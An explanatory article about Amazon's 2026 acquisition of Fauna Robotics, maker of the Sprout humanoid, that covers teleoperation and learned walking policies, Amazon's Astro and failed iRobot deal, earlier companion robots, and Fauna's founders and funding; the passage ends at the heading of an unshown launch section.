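# Amazon's acquisition of Fauna Robotics, maker of the humanoid robot Sprout

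## The purchase in brief, and the robotics terms it involves

Fauna Robotics is a New York company that makes Sprout, a small walking robot for shared spaces such as homes and schools. Amazon, the American online retailer and cloud-computing company, bought Fauna in March 2026, less than two months after Sprout's launch. Fauna's staff of about 50, including the founders Rob Cochran and Josh Merel, joined Amazon's Personal Robotics Group, which develops robots for the home (Wessling, 2026, *Amazon acquires humanoid developer Fauna Robotics*). Neither company disclosed the price.

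### What kind of robot Sprout is

A humanoid robot has a roughly human body plan: a head, a torso, two arms and, in Sprout's case, two walking legs. A social robot is used mainly to interact with people through speech, gesture and expression. Many robots are only one of these. Tesla's Optimus, for example, is humanoid, but Tesla plans to use it in factories. Sprout is both. Its head turns and nods, its eyebrows move, lights on its face change pattern, and it has microphones and speakers for conversation. Fauna engineers Aldarondo, Pervan, Corbalan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fauna Sprout*, their description of the robot, that most industrial humanoids have a blank glossy surface where the face would be.

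A robot's degrees of freedom are the independent ways its body can move. Each is usually one motorised joint, so an elbow that only bends has one. Sprout has 29, including two for its eyebrows. The count is a poor guide to skill. Sprout's grippers have one degree of freedom each, which lets them open and close. Fauna's engineers preferred them to hands with several fingers because the grippers are light and can survive a fall. A gripper can hold a toy block or a teddy bear, but it cannot turn a key between its fingers.

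### Who or what does the steering

Teleoperation means that a person controls a robot from a distance. Sprout's operator wears a virtual-reality headset and holds two hand controllers. The software measures the operator's arm length and torso height, then scales the operator's movements down to the robot's smaller body. Sprout also squats when the operator does.

Autonomy is a robot's ability to carry out a task without a person steering it. Sprout has some autonomy. Once it has a map of a building, a user can give it a destination, and its software plans a route and replans if somebody steps in the way. At a demonstration in Fauna's office in January 2026, staff could send it to check the break-room refrigerator, according to an Associated Press report carried by The Star, *Not ready for robots in homes?* (2026).

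Even under teleoperation, a policy controls Sprout's legs. A policy is a learned program that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. The operator sets the walking speed, turning rate, body height and arm positions, and the policy computes the leg movements. Sprout's policies use the recent positions of its joints, readings from a motion sensor and the last few actions to produce targets for the motors. Simpler software then caps the current and power that the motors may draw.

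Fauna's engineers trained the walking policies by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a numerical reward, rather than writing the rules by hand. A simulated robot receives a command, such as a speed to walk at, and tries a movement. A program scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make high-scoring movements more likely. This cycle repeats many times. Doing this on a real robot would be slow and would break it. In simulation, engineers can fit years of practice into a normal development schedule. But real motors and floors differ from simulated ones, so a real robot may stumble using a policy that worked in the simulator.

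The reward also shapes how the robot behaves when someone touches it. Compliance is a robot's tendency to yield when pushed instead of resisting with force. A stiff robot arm set to hold a position will press hard against anything that moves it, including a hand. Fauna's engineers trained Sprout with disturbances in simulation and rewarded policies that kept the robot stable while pushing back as little as possible. According to the company's launch statement (Fauna Robotics, 2026), Sprout can therefore stand beside a desk instead of in a cage, and sit on a chair instead of hanging from a gantry, the overhead frame from which laboratories often suspend humanoids. The company's claim is about the risk of injury, not strength, and Sprout cannot lift heavy objects.

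### Why teleoperation matters when reading robot news

The Associated Press photographed Sprout in Fauna's office on 14 January 2026. One picture shows the robot's dexterity, and its caption begins "While being operated remotely". The agency used the caption again in *Amazon buys Fauna Robotics, maker of the Sprout humanoid robot* (2026). In a second picture, Kel Guerin, a Fauna vice president, demonstrates how to operate the robot remotely.

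Other captions from that day are less informative. *Friendly Humanoid*, a set of the same agency's pictures on the site of the Bulgarian news agency BTA, shows Sprout getting up from lying face down and interacting with a person, with no mention of who was in control. That omission isn't evidence that the robot was acting autonomously. Fauna employees and the visiting reporter piloted it during the demonstration by game controller, phone app and headset, and the caption writer may not have recorded which pictures showed it being piloted.

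The distinction matters most for manipulation, which means picking up and handling things. Aldarondo and colleagues list autonomous manipulation, done without a human operator, among the abilities that Fauna might add later through software updates. A video of Sprout sorting toy bricks at a coffee table is therefore good evidence that its arms can reach, its grippers can hold, and it can keep its balance while kneeling. But it is very weak evidence that Sprout could find and sort the bricks if the operator took off the headset, because a person may be supplying the sight and judgement, which are the difficult parts of a household robot.

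Fauna openly describes teleoperation as a feature. The system also records what the operator did and what the robot sensed, and developers can train a new policy on the recordings. A skill that needs a human pilot this year may therefore become autonomous later, though the recordings don't guarantee it.

### A developer platform, not a consumer product

Sprout, which costs about $50,000, is a developer platform, meaning a robot with basic abilities and programming tools on which buyers build their own applications. A consumer product, by contrast, does something useful as soon as its owner switches it on. Sprout can walk, kneel, crawl and sit when it arrives, and it comes with a software development kit (SDK), the set of interfaces, examples and tools that a maker supplies to programmers. One example shows how to direct the robot around a room by voice.

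Sprout comes with the parts for conversation, including a program that listens for the phrase "hey robot", a speech recogniser and a synthetic voice, but no ready-made conversational agent that connects them. Customers who want one have to build it around a language model of their choice. Wessling says Sprout is not a home robot that helps the average person with chores.

The early customers for the robot Fauna was selling in March 2026 were organisations such as Disney and New York University. Some coverage of the sale obscured this, including Bloomberg's *Amazon Acquires Fauna Robotics, Entering Consumer Humanoid Field* (2026), which placed Amazon in a growing consumer market for humanoids. Amazon may be heading there, but that description does not fit the robot Fauna was selling at the time.

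### Why homes are harder than warehouses

Amazon has deployed more than a million robots in its warehouses but has had difficulty with home robots. Much of the reason is that it can arrange a warehouse to suit the machines. For example, one long-standing type of Amazon robot is a low wheeled unit that drives under a set of shelves, lifts it and carries it to a worker. These units steer by markers on the floor, in fenced areas that only trained staff may enter.

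Newer models need less of this help. Proteus, which Amazon introduced in 2022, moves among workers and was designed to haul carts weighing nearly 400 kg. Gil (2026), in *Amazon Now Has a Warehouse Robot That Understands Human Language*, describes a June 2026 version that accepts tasks in conversational language. But Proteus still works in Amazon's own facilities, around employees whom Amazon can train.

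Humanoid makers have mostly followed the same reasoning. Agility Robotics, an American company whose humanoids work in warehouses, is starting with jobs such as lifting bins onto high shelves in narrow aisles. This work requires two arms and good balance, and the robot can repeat it in a predictable setting, as Shao (2026) reported in *‘I do want a robot to lift my dad’*.

A home is much less predictable. Chairs move, people leave bags in the hallway, and last week's map is slightly wrong. Sprout's software handles some of this by combining a stored map with a continuously updated record of new obstacles. But in the January demonstration, Sprout turned sharply to avoid a person and hit its foot on a protruding table wheel that was too low for its cameras to see. It recovered its balance and walked on, which is a credit to its training. The demonstration took place in Fauna's own office, however,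 and a home with small children has many more objects at that height.

Stairs are a harder case of the same problem, because a robot has to judge where each step is before stepping on it. The policies that move Sprout's legs use measurements of the robot's own body and receive no camera images. Aldarondo and colleagues list visually guided walking among the abilities still to come.

Household objects are also hard for a robot to handle. Amazon found grasping items from crowded storage bins difficult enough to justify a robot with a sense of touch, Vulcan. A kitchen drawer is also crowded, and its contents can be wet, sharp or fragile, with no catalogue entry for any of them. Children and pets grab, climb and lie down in the way, and unlike warehouse workers, they can't be briefed on safety. Their presence is the strongest reason to make a home robot small and soft. Cochran complained that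 earlier humanoids were heavy enough to hurt anyone they fell on.

The lack of trained staff in a home may matter as much as any of this. Tye Brady, the chief technologist of Amazon Robotics, told a Fortune conference in December 2026 that Amazon handles about 13.5 billion packages a year. If robots handled 99% of them correctly, 135 million would still go wrong, so Amazon thinks in terms of 99.999%, which would leave 135,000 errors for warehouse employees to correct. A home robot that did fifty small jobs a day at 99% would fail about once every two days, and the only person available to correct the mistake might be the one who needed the robot's help.

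Brady's own example was of this kind. He would like a robot that could lift his 85-year-old father after a fall and help him into bed. Compliance alone would not be enough, because a robot that only yields cannot hold anyone up. The robot would have to push with the right force and keep correcting it as the man shifted his weight. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility, said at the same event that simulation cannot capture every such contact, and that insurers and safety regulators would also need time. He expects it to take "twenty, thirty years" before robots do household chores.

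Hurst's company sells to warehouses, so the forecast suits his business, just as the opposite view suited Cochran when he was launching Sprout. Cochran argued in *The Robot You're Looking For* (2026) that keeping humanoids in factories, fulfilment centres and laboratories misses the point of having them. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Hurst was talking about chores in general, while Fauna's engineers had in mind fetching things, handing them over and physical interaction with people. A robot could do those things in a home long before it could be trusted with the dishes, though it is unclear whether many households would pay for it.

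An Amazon job advertisement, since removed, described a robot that could find its way through changing home environments and operate independently alongside family members, according to International Business Times' *Amazon's $1,450 Home Robot Never Really Took Off* (2026).

### Timeline, 2021 to 2026

- September 2021: Amazon introduces Astro, a wheeled home robot with the Alexa voice assistant.
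- 2023: Amazon launches a version of Astro for businesses, and drops it less than a year later.
- January 2024: Amazon's attempt to buy iRobot, maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, ends, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).
- 2024: Cochran and Merel start Fauna Robotics, by the dating in Sacra's *Fauna Robotics*, an investor-research profile.
- 6 February 2025: Fauna makes the first sale of shares in its seed funding round, according to Sacra.
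- December 2025: iRobot files for bankruptcy protection.
- 27 January 2026: Fauna launches Sprout.
- Mid-March 2026: Amazon completes the purchase of Fauna, according to unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg.
- 24 March 2026: Amazon confirms the purchase.
- 4 June 2026: Amazon shows the version of Proteus that takes spoken-style instructions.
- 28 July 2026: The US Federal Communications Commission adds foreign-made humanoids to its Covered List of equipment that it treats as a security risk, as Miller (2026) reported in *FCC blocks new foreign-made power inverters and advanced robots*; new models cannot normally get the authorisation they need for sale, but Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) notes that already authorised ones can stay on the market.
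- 8 November 2026: The broadcaster CNBC reports that Amazon has assembled a new team to build a home robot.
- 7 December 2026: Brady and Hurst discuss robots in the home at the Fortune conference in San Francisco.

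## Home and social robots before Sprout, 2014 to 2025

### Astro, Amazon's first home robot

Amazon introduced its first home robot, Astro, four and a half years before it bought Fauna. Astro was a screen on a wheeled base, with a camera on an extending mast and a small cargo bin at the back. It had no arms, but it could bring its owners something that another person had put in the bin. It could also follow them from room to room with music or a video call. Owners who were out could send it to check whether they had left the stove on, or have it patrol the house and alert them if it detected someone it did not recognise. Amazon also suggested it for people looking after an elderly relative from a distance, who could set reminders and check in through the screen.

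Much of Astro's engineering went into moving around safely. It used simultaneous localisation and mapping, which means it built a map of its surroundings while working out its own position on that map. A separate safety processor helped it detect stairs and brake for pets. Owners could mark areas as off limits, and one button turned off the cameras, the microphones and all movement. Amazon gave Astro animated eyes and expressive sounds, and said many of its testers, who were Amazon employees, felt it was like part of the family. Early reviewers and some customers found Astro charming but lacking features they needed.

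Amazon first charged invited customers $999.99 for its Astro home robot and set the regular price at $1,449.99. Astro's four processors made it more vulnerable to supply shortages, which delayed the first deliveries until early 2022. "In many ways, we overbuilt the hardware there," said Dave Limp, then head of Amazon's devices business. Gurman and Day (2022) reported in *Amazon says a wide release of its Astro home robot is finally ‘in sight’* that Limp expected general sales within a year, once his team had improved the navigation. Astro could still have trouble navigating unusual rooms, such as one with floor-to-ceiling glass near a mirror.

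General sales never began. In July 2024 the home version cost $1,600 and was still available only by invitation, according to GeekWire. Amazon shipped it to only a few thousand customers in all, according to a CNBC count that International Business Times repeated in November 2026.

Limp had said in 2022 that hundreds of thousands of people had asked for an invitation. Asking was free, and he did not know how many of them would buy. Amazon decided how many invitations to send, so the small number of deliveries doesn't prove that the public rejected Astro. With so many people waiting, Amazon could have tested demand at any time by selling more robots. It may have judged that Astro was not good enough to sell widely, or that each one cost too much to make.

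Limp was surprised by how many businesses wanted an Astro. In November 2023 Amazon launched Astro for Business, a security robot for small and medium-sized companies that could map and patrol up to 5,000 square feet (about 465 square metres). It cost $2,350, plus $179 a month for the full set of subscriptions. The most expensive subscription let human agents steer the robot to the scene of an alarm.

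Amazon dropped the business version of Astro less than a year later. The robots stopped working on 25 September 2024, and Amazon advised owners to recycle them. It refunded the purchase price and added a $300 credit, but offered no way to convert a business robot into a home one. Lindo St. Angel, the vice president in charge, told staff that the company would focus entirely on home robots. Amazon says it still supports the original household Astro.

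### The attempt to buy iRobot

While Limp's team worked on Astro's navigation, Amazon was trying to buy iRobot, whose robots already navigated millions of homes. Three people from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's artificial intelligence laboratory founded iRobot in 1990, and it released the disc-shaped Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002. Later models mapped the house and could clean a particular room on request. In August 2022 Amazon agreed to buy the company for about $1.7 billion in cash.

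The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, began investigating the next month. Privacy was an early worry, since a Roomba's map is a floor plan of its owner's home. iRobot tried to reassure customers that the mapping would not lead to the sale of private information, according to The Robot Report. iRobot was also running short of money and borrowed $200 million to keep operating during the review. In July 2023 Amazon cut its offer to $1.42 billion to account for the debt.

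The European Commission, which reviews large mergers for the European Union, opened an in-depth investigation the same month. In November it issued a statement of objections, a formal document setting out its concerns about a deal, to which the companies can reply. iRobot's competitors sell their vacuum cleaners on Amazon's online marketplace, and the Commission feared that Amazon would use the marketplace against them once it owned the Roomba. Competition lawyers call this foreclosure. To establish it, regulators have to show that the merged company would be able to shut rivals out and would profit from doing so.

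The European Commission's *Commission sends Amazon Statement of Objections over proposed acquisition of iRobot* (2023) lists several ways Amazon would be able to hurt rival makers of robot vacuum cleaners. Amazon could remove rivals' products from its site, push them down the search results, withhold labels such as "Works With Alexa", or make it more expensive for rivals to advertise. This would hurt rivals because shoppers in France, Germany, Italy and Spain relied heavily on Amazon to discover and choose robot vacuum cleaners.

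Whether Amazon would profit from hiding rival vacuum cleaners is harder to judge, because it also earns money when they sell. In a hypothetical example, Amazon makes €60 in commission and advertising on each rival vacuum cleaner and €120 on each Roomba. If it hid the rival and lost 100 sales, it would give up €6,000, and it would come out ahead only if more than 50 of those 100 shoppers bought a Roomba instead. The Commission concluded that the gains, including data from additional Roomba owners, would probably exceed the losses, but it did not publish the figures behind that conclusion.

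The FTC had similar concerns. It looked at whether Amazon would favour its own products over rivals', and at the effects on innovation, new competitors and privacy.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority cleared the same purchase in June 2023. It agreed that Amazon could disadvantage other makers of robot vacuum cleaners, but found that the product had "limited strategic importance" and that competing smart-home systems could connect to several other robots with similar abilities.

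Evans (2024), in the law article *Amazon/iRobot*, uses the British findings in a broader attack on the Commission's case. His main argument is based on the Digital Markets Act, a European law that applies to Amazon and forbids the largest online platforms to rank their own products above similar ones from other sellers. A platform that breaks the law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for a repeat offence. Under its own guidelines, the Commission should consider whether the illegality of a tactic would deter a company from using it. Evans therefore argues that the Commission should have been much slower to assume that Amazon would push its rivals down in the search results.

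This is a good argument about ranking, but it covers only part of the case. Evans says the law would have banned the feared conduct "to a not insignificant extent", so it may not have covered every tactic. A ban also works only if the authorities detect violations and act quickly. Evans thinks they would, given the Commission's new powers, but the Commission had spent years on earlier cases of this kind and had reason to prefer stopping a merger to policing the merged company's search results indefinitely. Evans was also working from a press summary, because the Commission never published a final decision.

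Amazon and iRobot called off the deal on 29 January 2024, about two weeks before the Commission's deadline for a decision. Fortune (2024) reported that Amazon blamed "undue and disproportionate regulatory hurdles". Amazon paid iRobot a termination fee of $94 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon ends $1.7B acquisition deal for iRobot amid regulatory issues* (2024). Regulators' opposition ended the deal, but neither the Commission nor the FTC formally prohibited it, although news reports often say that regulators blocked it. A senior Commission official said afterwards that the evidence was strong and that Amazon had withdrawn to avoid a negative decision, but no court tested that claim.

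### What happened to iRobot

iRobot laid off 31% of its staff when the deal ended, and Colin Angle, its co-founder and chief executive, left. The termination fee was less than half the $200 million loan. The company warned in March 2025 that it might not survive, and it filed for bankruptcy protection that December. In January 2026 its main manufacturer and lender, Shenzhen Picea Robotics of China, took over all of its shares. iRobot (2026) says that it has created a separate American subsidiary, with a board of US citizens, to keep American customers' data apart from the Chinese owner.

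Angle blames the regulators for much of this. In a Fox Business interview (*iRobot co-founder says FTC's opposition to Amazon deal was 'wrong-minded'*), he called the FTC's opposition "wrong-minded" and argued that fewer people will start companies if they cannot count on being able to sell them. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, similarly argued that the purchase would have prevented the bankruptcy (ITIF, 2025). That is probably true in the narrow sense, since Amazon could easily have paid iRobot's debts.

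It is unclear whether the Roomba would have recovered if the deal had closed. iRobot's annual revenue had fallen from a peak of nearly $1.6 billion in 2021 to $891 million in 2023, before the deal collapsed, and it fell again to about $682 million in 2024. Angle told the *Hard Fork* podcast that the core problem was Chinese competitors, which had a protected home market to grow in (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘It’s a cage match’*). He also admitted that iRobot had been slow to offer a good mopping feature.

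iRobot said in court filings that it had cut prices and made expensive technical upgrades to keep up with rivals such as Ecovacs. Cyprus Mail's *Roomba maker iRobot files for bankruptcy protection in the US* (2025) also cites a 46% US tariff on goods from Vietnam, where iRobot made vacuum cleaners for the US market. Its US revenue was down 33% in the last quarter reported before the bankruptcy, according to OPB's *Roomba maker files for bankruptcy, weighed down by debt and tariffs* (2025).

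The 77% fall in iRobot's share price between November 2023 and May 2024, which Evans cites as evidence of the harm that the regulators did, overstates that harm. While the offer stood, investors were pricing in the chance that Amazon would pay a premium for their shares, and part of the fall came from the end of that chance. In a post that Gruber (2025) quotes, Matt Stoller, an American writer on monopoly, traces the damage to a hedge fund's attack on the company a decade before the bankruptcy, but iRobot's best year for revenue came well after that attack.

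The review probably did iRobot some harm. It lasted almost eighteen months, during which the company took on debt and waited while its competitors released new models. A quick decision either way would have prevented this. But the decline in sales was already severe, and the tariffs came later and had nothing to do with Amazon. The bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence that the regulators misjudged the deal's effect on competition, which was the question they had to answer.

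### Robots sold as company: Jibo, Cozmo and Vector

Several companies tried to sell families robots mainly on their personality, rather than on a practical use like the Roomba's floor cleaning, and nearly all of them failed.

Cynthia Breazeal, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began taking orders for Jibo in July 2014 through a crowdfunding campaign that raised more than $3.6 million. Jibo was about 28 cm tall and sat on a table or kitchen counter. It could not move around, but it swivelled to face whoever was speaking. It could also recognise family members, take photographs, tell jokes and dance.

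Jibo's maker delivered the robot in late 2017, well behind schedule, for $899. By then Amazon had been selling its Echo speaker for three years. The Echo had no face and did not move, but it cost far less and could do more of what people asked of a voice assistant. Jibo's maker ran out of money and sold its assets in 2018.

Jibo depended on its maker's servers for much of what it did. In early 2019 the robots began playing a farewell message telling owners that the servers would soon shut down and thanking them for having Jibo around. The Japanese telecommunications group NTT later bought the technology, intending to sell to hospitals and schools.

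Anki, a San Francisco company founded by graduates of Carnegie Mellon University's robotics programme, kept its prices much lower. Its Cozmo, released in 2016 for $180, was a palm-sized toy vehicle with a lifting arm and a screen that showed a pair of eyes. It played games with light-up cubes and acted sulky when it lost. Children could also program it. Vector, which followed in 2018 at $250, looked much the same but had a more powerful computer inside, so it could move around a desk on its own and answer questions without a phone.

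Anki sold large numbers of low-priced robots and raised around $200 million from investors, but its sales did not cover the cost of development. It closed in the spring of 2019 after a new round of funding fell through at a late stage.

Cozmo could keep working without Anki because it relied on an app on the owner's phone. Vector could still move around by itself, but its voice commands needed a server. Digital Dream Labs, a small company in Pittsburgh, bought Anki's assets and kept the voice service running for owners who paid a subscription. Some subscribers later complained of long interruptions.

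### Moxie and the cost of conversation

Embodied, a Californian company, designed Moxie for children aged roughly five to ten. Its founder, Paolo Pirjanian, had been iRobot's chief technology officer. Moxie was a tabletop robot with an animated face and movable arms. It talked with children about their feelings, read with them and led breathing exercises. The company presented it as a way to practise social skills. It cost about $1,500 at its launch in 2020 and $799 by the end.

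Later versions of Moxie used large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The models made its conversation much less scripted, but they also made the robot almost entirely dependent on servers that Embodied had to pay for.

In December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing because its lead investor had pulled out of a funding round. It warned that Moxie would stop working within days or weeks and said it could not refund most customers. It also provided a letter to help parents explain the loss to their children. Some families posted videos of children crying as they said goodbye.

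Embodied then released software that let owners run a replacement server on a home computer, which saved some of the robots. The software was less useful to parents who had never set up a server, and owners still had to pay an outside company for the language model.

Amazon would be less likely than Embodied to run out of money while supporting a product, but it was not short of money when it shut down Astro for Business. Owners of a robot that depends on servers need its maker to stay solvent and be willing to keep supporting it. Software that runs on the robot itself gives them some protection but adds to the hardware's cost, as Astro's four processors did.

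### Pepper and NAO

SoftBank, a Japanese technology and telecommunications group with far more money than any of these start-ups, unveiled Pepper in 2014 and began selling it to Japanese households the next year. Pepper was 120 cm tall, with arms, a tablet computer on its chest and wheels instead of legs. SoftBank designed it to read people's emotions from their faces and voices and respond to them. The robot cost ¥198,000, then about $1,600, but the monthly service and insurance plans brought the total to more than ¥1 million over three years.

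The first batch of 1,000 Pepper robots sold out within a minute. Most later ones went to shops, banks and care homes, where they greeted visitors and answered simple questions. Many of these businesses found that the novelty wore off and that staff or a touchscreen did the job better. Reuters reported in 2021 that SoftBank had stopped production the year before, after making about 27,000.

NAO is the most similar of these robots to Sprout. It is a walking humanoid, 58 cm tall, and its French maker, Aldebaran, sold it mainly to universities and schools that wrote their own programs for it. It cost roughly $8,000 to $16,000, depending on the year. SoftBank took control of Aldebaran in 2012 and sold it to a German company, United Robotics Group, in 2022. Aldebaran became insolvent in 2025, and Maxvision, a Chinese company, bought its main assets that summer.

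NAO's basic programs run on the robot's own computer, so a school could keep using the one it had, though repairs and spare parts became uncertain. NAO lasted for about seventeen years, much longer than the robots that companies sold to families. It was used steadily in research, where buyers need a dependable machine for experiments rather than a companion. Fauna chose the same kind of customer for Sprout, at several times the price. NAO's history suggests that such customers can keep a robot in use for a long time but may be too few to keep its maker in business.

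### What children learn from robots

Many of those experiments were about teaching. *Social robots for education* (Belpaeme et al., 2018) reviewed 101 papers on robots as tutors or fellow learners, in which NAO was the most common robot. Where the papers gave enough detail, the reviewers calculated an effect size, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores. The average effect size for learning outcomes was 0.70. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical child taught by a robot would do better than about three-quarters of the children in the comparison group. The effect on attitudes and feelings, such as enjoyment, was 0.59.

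An effect of 0.70 is large for education, close to what studies find for human tutors. But it came from small experiments, many of which lasted a single session, when a robot is most exciting. Some comparison groups used a screen, while others had a different version of the robot or no tutor at all. The average is therefore weak evidence about whether a school should buy a robot instead of a tablet.

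Vogt, van den Berghe, de Haas and colleagues (2019) tested that directly in *Second Language Tutoring Using Social Robots*. They gave 194 Dutch children, aged about five or six, seven lessons covering 34 English words. Some children learned with a NAO and a tablet, and others used the tablet alone. In one of the two robot groups, NAO also acted out the words with gestures. A control group danced with the robot but had no English lessons.

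The children who had lessons learned more words than the control group and still knew more when tested again a few weeks later. But those with the robot did no better on the tests than those with only the tablet, and the gestures made no measurable difference. The study is stronger evidence than the average in the review because it was much larger, ran over several weeks and compared the robot with a cheap alternative. However, it covered only vocabulary, and much of the teaching took place on the tablet in every group.

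*Interactive Robots as Social Partners and Peer Tutors for Children* (Kanda, Hirano, Eaton and Ishiguro, 2004) describes one of the first long trials, which put English-speaking robots in a Japanese primary school for two weeks. Children crowded around the robots at first, but the novelty had worn off for most of them by the second week. Those who kept talking to the robots improved their English, but they may have been the pupils keenest to learn it anyway.

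A study of children with autism had better results. Scassellati, Boccanfuso, Huang and colleagues (2018) put a robot in the homes of 12 children, aged 6 to 12, for a month. Each child spent half an hour a day with the robot and a parent or other carer on stories and games about social situations, which got harder or easier depending on the child's progress. The children stayed engaged all month. They also got better at joint attention (following another person's gaze or gesture to an object) with an adult when the robot was absent.

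The study had no control group, so some of the improvement might have come from half an hour a day of a carer's undivided attention rather than from the robot. But the robot had a specific purpose, a carer took part in every session, and the activities changed as the child improved. Most robots sold to families offered much less structure, and owners had to find their own uses for them.

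## Fauna's founding and the launch of Sprout, 2024 to January 2026

### The founders

Most companion robots sold to families had disappeared by the time Cochran and Merel started Fauna in 2024. In an Associated Press report carried by The Star, Cochran called the earlier products brilliant attempts and said the technology "wasn't quite there". That only partly explains the failures, since Moxie's maker ran out of money even though the robot could hold unscripted conversations.

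The two founders had worked together at CTRL-labs, a New York company that developed a wristband for controlling computers. The band picked up electrical signals in the forearm, so a slight finger movement could work as a click. Facebook, now Meta, bought CTRL-labs in 2019. Cochran then spent four years at the bank Goldman Sachs. Merel had specialized in movement research at Meta and at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

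Fauna had a third founder, Lerrel Pinto, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta acquires robot software startup Assured Robot Intelligence* (2026), though Fauna's launch announcement in January 2026 named only Cochran and Merel as co-founders. Pinto was a computer scientist at New York University who wanted robots to do chores and help care for elderly people. Training such robots takes a lot of data, so Pinto had robots collect and label their own, and built what was then the world's largest robotics data set, according to MIT Technology Review's *Lerrel Pinto*. Meta acquired his next company, Assured Robot Intelligence, in May 2026.

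The founders hired Diego Aldarondo, who had done research with Merel, and Ana Pervan, who had worked on self-driving cars. Anthony Moschella, who had helped design Peloton's exercise bikes and treadmills, took charge of hardware. Fauna's mission was to "increase play and reduce work for humankind", according to an early job listing on the site of NYU ITP (2024), a graduate programme in art and technology.

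### Simulated bodies that learned to walk

In 2017 Merel was part of a DeepMind team that trained simulated bodies, including a humanoid, to cross obstacle courses. The team rewarded the bodies mainly for moving forward and did not specify where they should put their feet. They fell over at first, but with practice they learned to run, jump over gaps and get past barriers. Training on varied courses produced sturdier movement than training on simple ones. The humanoid flung its arms about as it ran because the reward did not depend on how it looked.

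One remedy, which Merel worked on in later research, is to reward a simulated body for copying a recording of real movement. At each moment a program compares the body's pose with the recorded one and gives a higher score the closer they are. The policy's task is still hard because the recording shows the positions of the limbs but not the forces that produced them.

Merel, Aldarondo and their colleagues used this method to build a virtual rat, which they described in a 2024 study in Nature. They trained the virtual rat's artificial neural network to reproduce the recorded movements of real rats. The network's activity predicted activity in the real rats' brains better than measurements of their movements did.

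TechSpot connects this research with the way Fauna trained Sprout, and Fauna's methods support the connection. Its engineers also trained Sprout's walking policies in simulation, and they trained policies for short movements between postures to copy human motion capture and animation. However, the rat study was neuroscience, and its network never controlled a real body. Merel's research gave Fauna unusual experience, but rivals could use the same basic technique. Training robots in simulation was controversial when he began but had become common by 2026.

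### Funding

In February 2025, AlleyWatch (2025), a news site about New York start-ups, reported that Fauna had raised $16.6 million from 28 investors. The figure came from a notice that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission when they sell shares privately, which does not have to name the investors. Fauna was offering $17.1 million of shares in total.

Secondary sources usually put Fauna's total funding at $30 million but disagree about the details. Sacra describes a $30 million seed round in 2025 that included the money reported in the February notice. It says Kleiner Perkins, a Californian venture capital firm, led the round and Quiet Capital and Lux Capital also took part. A start-up directory gives the same total but lists Lux as the lead investor and dates the round to 10 July 2025. Both could be describing a round that grew over several months, in which case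 Fauna raised about $13.4 million after the February notice.

Kleiner Perkins has confirmed that it invested but not how much. Fushman (2026), in *Fauna Robotics + Amazon*, wrote that the firm had been involved since 2025. He had met Cochran and Merel when they were building CTRL-labs, and he called investing in their new company "an immediate yes". No sum was given, so $16.6 million remains the best-documented figure, though $30 million is plausible. Even $30 million is modest for a company designing its own walking robot, since Anki had raised far more to make much simpler machines.

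### The comparison with personal computers

Fauna's founders decided to sell to developers because they thought too few people could work on humanoids. *Fauna Sprout* sorts most existing humanoids into two groups: industrial robots that independent developers usually could not get, and academic designs that were hard to manufacture. Researchers who could not safely let a robot near people tended to test brief tasks in tidy, controlled rooms. Teachers and designers were mostly shut out because keeping a humanoid working required expert knowledge of motor control, calibration and maintenance.

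Cochran compares this with computing before the personal computer. He told Oitzman (2026), in *Introducing Sprout, a new humanoid development platform*, that the Apple II computer and the programming language BASIC made it possible to be an "application developer", someone who could write a useful program without being an expert in the machine. Interesting applications followed, and then a bigger market. In his launch essay, Cochran added that the breakthrough uses of humanoids would not come from any single company. He expected one team to solve a problem in handling objects, for example, and publish the solution so that the next team could attempt something harder.

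The history of the Apple II supports him on this point. Apple introduced it in 1977 with BASIC built in, and its most important early application came from outside the company. Dan Bricklin and Bob Frankston wrote VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, and many businesses bought an Apple II just to run it.

The comparison is much weaker on price. The Apple II started at $1,298, or roughly $7,000 in 2026 money, so Sprout, at $50,000, costs about seven times as much. Very few of the keen hobbyists who could save up for an Apple II could do the same for Sprout. Cochran wrote that Sprout had to be "affordable" and that developers should not have to worry about breaking expensive hardware. Most university departments would worry about breaking a $50,000 robot, even one built to survive falls. heise online's *Fauna Robotics launches Sprout humanoid robot for research and development*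 judged the price too high for an average household.

Sprout is closer to the minicomputers of the 1960s in its price and its buyers. The PDP-8, for example, cost $18,000 in 1965, or well over $150,000 in today's money. Laboratories bought it and wrote their own programs for it, and many of these laboratories could never have afforded a larger computer. An expensive machine can therefore widen access, but mainly for people at institutions that can buy one.

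Sharing a Sprout makes its price less of a barrier. Two Dartmouth College professors created BASIC in 1964 so that students could share one large computer through many terminals. Students cannot all move the same robot at once, but they can write and test programs in simulation and take turns with the real Sprout. Fauna supplies digital models of the robot for the simulations.

People who want to learn about walking robots also have far cheaper options. In August 2026 the AI company Hugging Face introduced Microduck, a $400 two-legged robot. It is about 25 cm tall, with 15 motors and a beak that can pick things up, and developers can teach it new skills by reinforcement learning, according to McNeal (2026), in *This duck-shaped robot is almost cute enough to make you forget its AI*. A student could learn a lot about training policies from a Microduck at less than a hundredth of Sprout's price,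 but it would be little use for studying how a child responds to a robot at eye level or how a robot should hand someone a cup.

American laboratories could already buy larger programmable humanoids too. Fauna's engineers acknowledge that models from the Chinese companies Unitree and Booster had become popular with US students and researchers, partly because they cost less. Some Unitree humanoids cost under $20,000, but with a full set of sensors and computers they cost about as much as Sprout, according to WIRED's *This Humanoid Is Ready to Bring You a Toothbrush* (2026). Fauna's argument is therefore stronger on safety than on access, because researchers already had humanoids they could program but few that they would want a child to play with.

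A lower price would not make robot skills as portable as computer software. VisiCalc worked the same way on every suitable Apple II, but a skill that one laboratory teaches its Sprout may fail in another building, where the lighting, floor and furniture are different. Cochran's plan for teams to build on one another's work depends on making skills transfer between such settings, which is still a hard research problem.

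### The launch

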